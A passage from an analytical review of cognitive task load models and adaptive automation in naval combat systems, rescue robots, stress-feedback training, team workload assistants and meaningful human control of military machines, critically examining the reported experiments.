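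Training also affected the count. Warfare officers left more signals open than assistants did, mainly in the smuggling scenarios. De Greef and Arciszewski explained that assistants learn to build a complete picture, while officers learn to concentrate on possible threats and leave the easy cases to an assistant, which they could not do here because they worked without one. A system that treated every open signal as a sign of overload would wrongly classify an officer who was setting sensible priorities as overloaded.

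### The 60 percent gain

The same experiment also compared the combat management system with and without adaptive automation under high workload. Performance was clearly better with adaptive automation, while reported workload and trust did not differ. In *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx (2010) reported efficiency gains of 60 percent overall and 65 percent in the more complicated "asymmetrical" scenarios, and found no negative side effects.

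They too had tested eight naval officers in a realistic command environment, so the figures probably come from the same eight people and should not count as an independent replication. The performance data in the 2009 account were tracks handled and reaction times to signals, so "efficiency" most likely refers to the speed or amount of work. A gain in efficiency does not mean the officers judged ships and aircraft more accurately.

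A gain of 60 percent is large, but very little of it can be credited to the cognitive task load model. The triggers relied mainly on performance and less on the indicators derived from the model. Some of the gain may also have come from having more automation, regardless of its timing. To isolate the model's contribution, researchers would need to compare two adaptive systems that differ only in whether the trigger includes the load indicators.

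The indicators could still help the system choose what kind of support to give. Many tracks awaiting a first identification suggest that the officer is short of time, and the machine can take over some of them. If the officer has examined many tracks but left them as "unknown", this suggests that the officer lacks information, and a helicopter flight may be more useful. Response times alone would not distinguish the two situations.

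### Operators who adapt as well

The unchanged workload ratings fit an objection that Veltman and Jansen had raised against adaptive automation. When a task becomes harder, operators can adapt by putting in more effort or by lowering their goals, which may mean working more slowly, skipping less important tasks or accepting more errors. A high heart rate can therefore accompany perfectly good performance, and an operator can feel comfortable while leaving work undone. De Greef and Arciszewski thought that their participants had lowered their goals by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship, a reasonable strategy for people used to eight-hour watches.

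Any single indicator can mislead the system, so De Greef and Arciszewski combined performance with the load from the surroundings. They warned against relying only on measures of how the operator feels or reacts, and in their experiment performance revealed a problem that the ratings had missed. Combining indicators is therefore a good way to address the difficulty of measuring overload.

It is a weaker answer to Veltman and Jansen's other concern, that two adaptive systems may work against each other. Suppose an officer works harder during a busy period. The machine detects the load and takes over some tracks just as the officer is getting the work under control. The officer then has to find out what the machine has done, and when the load falls, the machine hands the tracks back. Better measurements would not prevent this, because the machine would have measured the load correctly each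 time. Veltman and Jansen cited earlier experiments in which performance suffered when control passed between human and machine too often.

They also doubted that a rise in task complexity alone justified automation. If the operator is still coping, taking work away may only weaken their understanding of the situation. This objection applies to a trigger based on the number of tracks, which can be high even when an experienced officer is coping well.

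Veltman and Jansen accepted adaptive automation in narrower circumstances. A system could hold back unimportant messages from a busy operator or pass new tasks to a colleague. It could take over the main task if the operator had stopped adapting, for instance by failing to increase effort as demands became very high. To recognise this, the system would need to know the task's demands and importance as well as the operator's state.

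## Robots, stress and human-agent teams, 2010 to 2026

Veltman and Jansen had warned that performance can suffer when control passes too often between a person and a machine. A later model for rescue robots weighs the operator's load against the drawbacks of each change. Giele (2013) developed the model in a master's thesis at Utrecht University. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* (Giele, Mioch and colleagues, 2015), which Neerincx co-authored, presents the calculation and an experiment.

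### Choosing how much a robot does

The model sets the robot's autonomy separately for each task. In navigation, for example, the operator can steer the robot continuously or set waypoints and let it drive between them. A computer lists the possible ways to divide the tasks and discards those that cannot work, such as giving a task to a robot that lacks the sensors for it. It then gives each remaining option two scores between 0 and 1.

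The first score is for load. The computer uses the three load factors to predict whether that division of tasks would put the operator in a problem region. If not, the score is 1. Otherwise, the score depends on the region and on how long the operator has already been in it.

| Predicted region | On entering | After 5 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive lock-up | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
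| Overload | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Vigilance or underload | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

The bottom row differs from Neerincx's model because vigilance and underload lower the score immediately, by as much as overload does. In his model, they cause no problem in the first five minutes.

The second score is for continuity. A task that stays as it was scores 1. It scores 0.5 if the robot takes over more of it, 0.2 if the operator has to do more of it, and 0 if it is entirely new to the operator. If the last reallocation was less than five minutes ago, each changed task loses up to another 0.25, with a larger deduction for a more recent change. The continuity score is the average over all the operator's tasks, and the two scores count equally:

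utility = (load score + continuity score) / 2

Suppose an operator with four tasks has been overloaded for two and a half minutes. Changing nothing scores 0.25 for load and 1 for continuity, which gives a utility of 0.63. Letting the robot drive between waypoints changes one of the four tasks, so continuity falls to 0.875. If the computer predicts that this would end the overload, the load score is 1 and the utility is 0.94, so the robot takes over the driving.

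If the operator is underloaded a minute later, keeping the new arrangement has a utility of 0.75, while returning the driving to the operator has a utility of 0.88, even after the deduction for a recent change. The computer would therefore hand the task straight back. The deduction is meant to discourage frequent handovers, but it is too small to prevent them in a case like this, because it is averaged over four tasks and only one has changed.

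### What "mostly reacted as intended" means

In the experiment, participants explored a virtual office building after an earthquake and marked victims and large obstacles on a map. The robot's autonomy could change in four tasks: navigation, avoiding obstacles, recognising victims and processing information. Twelve people completed three 15-minute sessions each, and another completed one. The computer calculated their load continuously and searched for a better division of tasks whenever the load entered a problem region.

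Giele and colleagues concluded that the participants' load "mostly reacted to the model as intended". They compared the predicted change in each factor with the actual change from the two minutes before a reallocation to the two minutes after it. The correlations were 0.43 for time occupied, 0.32 for the level of information processing and 0.29 for task-set switches. The first two were statistically significant, and the third narrowly missed significance (p = .06).

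These correlations are modest, and even for time occupied, the prediction accounts for less than a fifth of the observed variation. The p-values imply a little over 40 reallocations in total, about one per session, so handovers like those in the example above cannot have been common. Some of the agreement may also have arisen because the computer intervened only when load was extreme, and extreme load tends to return towards normal anyway. A comparison group with a fixed division of tasks would have shown how much of the change was due to the reallocation.

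The participants were unimpressed with the reallocations, rating their timing 2.65 and their appropriateness 2.10 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. They found it hard to trust the model and disliked having no control over the division of tasks. A reallocation can reduce load as predicted and still be a poor decision, because the formula doesn't include who is better at a task or who would rather do it. Giele and colleagues proposed adding both factors, setting the boundaries of the problem regions for each person, and letting the computer decide only when workload is high. At other times it would make suggestions.

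Later work on rescue robots gave people more control over the software. Kruijff-Korbayová, Racioppa and colleagues (2018), in *Persistent Expectation Management in Human-Robot Teaming (WP5)*, describe a European project in which software proposed task assignments to the leader of a disaster-response team. Users could see and change the working agreements that governed the software's behaviour. The project still used the load model, in Mioch's cognitive task load analysis of the team leader.

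### Adding stress and emotion

Two operators with the same tasks may perform differently because one feels threatened by the situation. Iris Cohen's doctoral thesis at Delft, *Improving trainees' performances while under stress using real-time feedback* (2015), combined Neerincx's load model with theories of stress and emotion to account for such reactions. Neerincx supervised the thesis.

In the resulting Cognitive Performance and Error (COPE) model, a task's goals and demands influence how demanding a person finds it and how they appraise it. People see the task as a challenge if they feel able to cope and as a threat if they don't. Appraisal and perceived demand affect the person's emotional state, and together they influence the choice of coping strategy, such as concentrating on solving the problem or on controlling distress. The strategy affects performance. Cohen left coping out of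 the experiments because the available questionnaires were too long to use during a task.

The main test took place in two ship's bridge simulators at the Royal Netherlands Naval College. Students followed a suspected smuggling ship, prepared to board it and then received a distress call that required a search and rescue. Trainers afterwards rated each student's performance on every task. Ten of the 26 participants provided complete data, which Cohen divided into 1,168 one-minute observations.

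In this test, trainers and students rated the demand of each task on a single ten-point scale, rather than rating the three load factors separately. If a student was doing several tasks in the same minute, Cohen added the tasks' ratings together, so the measure partly reflects the number of simultaneous tasks.

The trainers' ratings of demand had almost no correlation with performance in the same minute (r = 0.03). They were related to performance only in a regression that also included appraisal and heart measurements, where each extra point of demand predicted a drop in performance of 0.06 of a standard deviation. The students' own ratings of demand added nothing significant. Students performed better when they felt more challenged, but also when they felt more threatened, which fits poorly with a model in which feeling threatened is supposed to be harmful.

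Cohen's predictions of performance correlated strongly with the trainers' ratings (r = 0.77). But the regression gave each student a separate baseline, so it contained information about who usually did well. Without those baselines, the correlation was 0.56. When Cohen predicted each student's performance from the data of the other nine, it fell to 0.17, or about 3 percent of the variation. This last figure is the relevant one because a training system has to work for students it has not seen before.

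Errors were hard to predict because they were rare. Cohen identified them from the trainers' comments, and about 91 percent of the minutes contained none. The first regression reached 91 percent accuracy by never predicting an error. Cohen then gave the minutes with errors more weight, and the revised version classified 68 percent correctly, compared with 52 percent for a version without the COPE variables. It was 67 percent accurate for new students, but the correlation between predicted and actual errors was only 0.13.

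An earlier naval model, by Neerincx, Kennedie and colleagues in 2009, was closer to Neerincx's factors. Cohen reports that it used objective measures of load and predicted performance in a ship control centre with 74 to 86 percent accuracy, and that it was somewhat less accurate on a real ship than in a simulator. These percentages are not directly comparable with Cohen's correlations, but they suggest that the single rating scale may explain the weak result for demand in the bridge simulator.

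A simulated Mars mission gave another reason to be cautious about ratings, because they did not separate the three load factors. Six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft and rated all three factors after computer tasks every two weeks. Their three ratings agreed so closely that Cohen averaged them into one. The tasks may have been high or low on all three factors at once, or the men may have rated only how hard each task felt.

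### Feedback during a stressful task

Cohen used the regressions in a feedback system. A screen showed trainees their heart rate, their predicted performance and their chances of making four types of error (planning, communication, speed and task division). Only the heart measurements were live. For demand and appraisal, the system used average values Cohen had collected beforehand for each task, and someone had to select the current task by hand.

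In the bridge simulator, trainees received feedback during one half of the scenario. Their performance ratings did not improve, averaging 6.04 with feedback and 6.25 without it. Planning errors fell from 1.08 to 0.40 per person, and speed errors from 1.67 to 0.92. Both reductions were statistically significant, but there were 12 trainees, and only the drop in speed errors would remain significant after a strict correction for testing several types of error. Cohen counted errors from the trainers' comments, and the trainers could see that feedback screens were in use, so they may have commented less because they expected the screens to help.

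A laboratory experiment produced the opposite pattern. Participants fought fires on a virtual ship with different combinations of feedback. Their performance scores were higher with feedback than without (p = .02), but the number of errors did not change significantly. No particular type of feedback accounted for the improvement. Cohen concluded from the two experiments that feedback improves performance under stress, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests because each benefit appeared in only one experiment.

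The predictions may not have caused the gains. Most of the bridge simulator trainees who answered a question about the feedback did not believe it had affected their performance, and those who reported how often they had looked at it averaged about six times. Cohen suggested that the screen might just have reminded them that they could make mistakes. A display of fixed warnings would have been a useful comparison.

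### Load from one second to the next

Cohen's system made predictions for each minute, and Neerincx's shortest category of work is "under 5 minutes". Load can change much faster than that. In *Real-time prediction of fluctuations in cognitive workload*, a 2021 study, participants monitored and refuelled a fleet of simulated drones while responding to a simple signal about every four seconds. Poor responses to the signal indicated that they had little spare mental capacity.

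The measure detected the higher load of supervising more drones. The researchers then tried to predict load from what had just happened in the task. Whether events had occurred was a weak predictor, but measures of how well participants were keeping track of the drones' fuel levels were much better.

This is a problem for any trigger that only counts events or objects, as the naval indicators did with ships and aircraft. Two operators may face the same number of events while one has a clear picture of the situation and the other has lost track. The drone method could help tell them apart, but it needs data from people already doing the task, so unlike the load factors, it cannot be used before the system exists.

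### Electronic partners and colleagues

Adaptive automation in the navy adjusted the work of one officer, but Neerincx and others also designed "electronic partners", or ePartners, to support a whole group. Cohen describes ePartners for long space missions that would monitor the astronauts' cognitive task load and emotions and help them cope with the strain of living and working together. Tjerk de Greef, who had worked on the naval triggers, wrote the doctoral thesis *ePartners for dynamic task allocation and coordination* (2012).

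TNO applied a related idea to dynamic positioning, in which a computer holds a ship in place. The operator has little to do in calm conditions but must still be available. TNO's support system lets the operator leave the bridge and do other work, then calls them back when conditions become more demanding. The designers built on the navy's adaptive automation and paid particular attention to whether operators would trust the system too much or too little. Both the project and the load model deal with long, uneventful watches.

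Such a system relieves boredom but creates a handover when the operator returns to the bridge. The operator then has to find out what has changed just as the situation is becoming difficult. The system must therefore call the operator early enough to leave time for this, so it has to forecast the demands as well as measure them.

*Value sensitive design of a virtual assistant for workload harmonization in teams* (Harbers and Neerincx, 2017) presents an assistant designed for railway traffic control, where Neerincx had studied momentary overload in 1996. The assistant measures each controller's workload, shows it to the whole team and helps redistribute tasks among colleagues. A focus group assessed a prototype favourably, but that does not establish whether teams would perform better with it.

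The assistant can balance the work only if people give up some privacy. A controller who often appears overloaded may look less competent, and one with a low load may look idle. For *Value sensitive design of automated workload distribution support for traffic control teams* (2014), Harbers and Neerincx held a workshop to find out how such support would affect the security, autonomy and privacy of those involved, and used the results to recommend ways of limiting the harm. In the 2017 design, they treated privacy as a requirement alongside insight into the team's workload and the wish to help others.

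How much privacy people lose also depends on what the software measures. One of Cohen's naval trainees said it would be unpleasant if subordinates could see an officer's heart rate rise. A list of the officer's current tasks reveals less, because it describes the work and not the officer's reaction to it. But it gives less warning that the officer is struggling.

### Human control of military machines

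In the work described so far, the main reason to move a task was that somebody had too much or too little to do. In military work, some tasks may have to stay with a person regardless of load. Neerincx and three TNO colleagues, including van Diggelen and van den Bosch, addressed this in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023). They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as safety or privacy. Under meaningful human control, only people make moral decisions.

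People must also have enough time, information and awareness of the situation to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of an automated car that unexpectedly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver cannot really intervene but takes the blame for a fault in the design. This concern with impossible tasks links the definition of control to the load model, though the definition does not depend on the model's three factors or specify how much time is enough. Designers could estimate the time needed in a given emergency with a timeline like the one for the frigate.

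The two approaches can conflict. A naval combat management system can relieve a busy officer by deciding whether a ship is friendly or hostile. But van Diggelen and colleagues warn that such a classification may lead someone further down the chain to use force. If the classification counts as a moral decision, the system is not allowed to make it, even when the officer is overloaded.

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose letting people make many of these decisions in advance. A torpedo carries out a decision that someone made before launching it, and an officer could similarly set limits on the automation before a busy period. People have more time to think beforehand but less information about the situation, so they also need to be able to adjust the plan as events unfold. It is sometimes unclear whether a weapon is only carrying out an earlier decision. A naval mine that explodes when it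 recognises the sound of a certain type of ship has more room for interpretation than a torpedo with a fixed target, and van Diggelen and colleagues leave such cases to expert judgement.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) rejects the word "control" because control conflicts with autonomy, including the autonomy human commanders give their subordinates. It defines control as directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene. Van Diggelen and colleagues already count orders given in advance as control, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

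Human control also requires people to have the capacity to check what machines do. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider a submarine technician who must review cybersecurity alerts and an AI system's reasoning about them while also operating the combat system. Physiological methods can estimate cognitive load with over 90 percent accuracy in the laboratory, but they need body-worn sensors and eye trackers, which Conklin and colleagues consider impractical on a submarine. They propose estimating load from data the vessel already records. For example, more than 15 nearby ships or other contacts, or three or more manoeuvres in an hour, would indicate high load.

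Conklin and colleagues' rule resembles the naval indicators of 2009 but is coarser. De Greef and Arciszewski's students reported a higher workload with 34 tracks than with 19, while the rule puts both in the same category. Its estimate also applies to the whole control room, so it cannot identify which person is overloaded.

When load is high, the system would withhold less important alerts. It would be more cautious about withholding them when the submarine's communications were open to attack. Conklin and colleagues recognise that a busy technician might come to approve whatever the AI system decides, so they propose recording every hidden alert and regularly requiring a person to review a sample. They have not yet tested whether conditions on board predict how well people review alerts.
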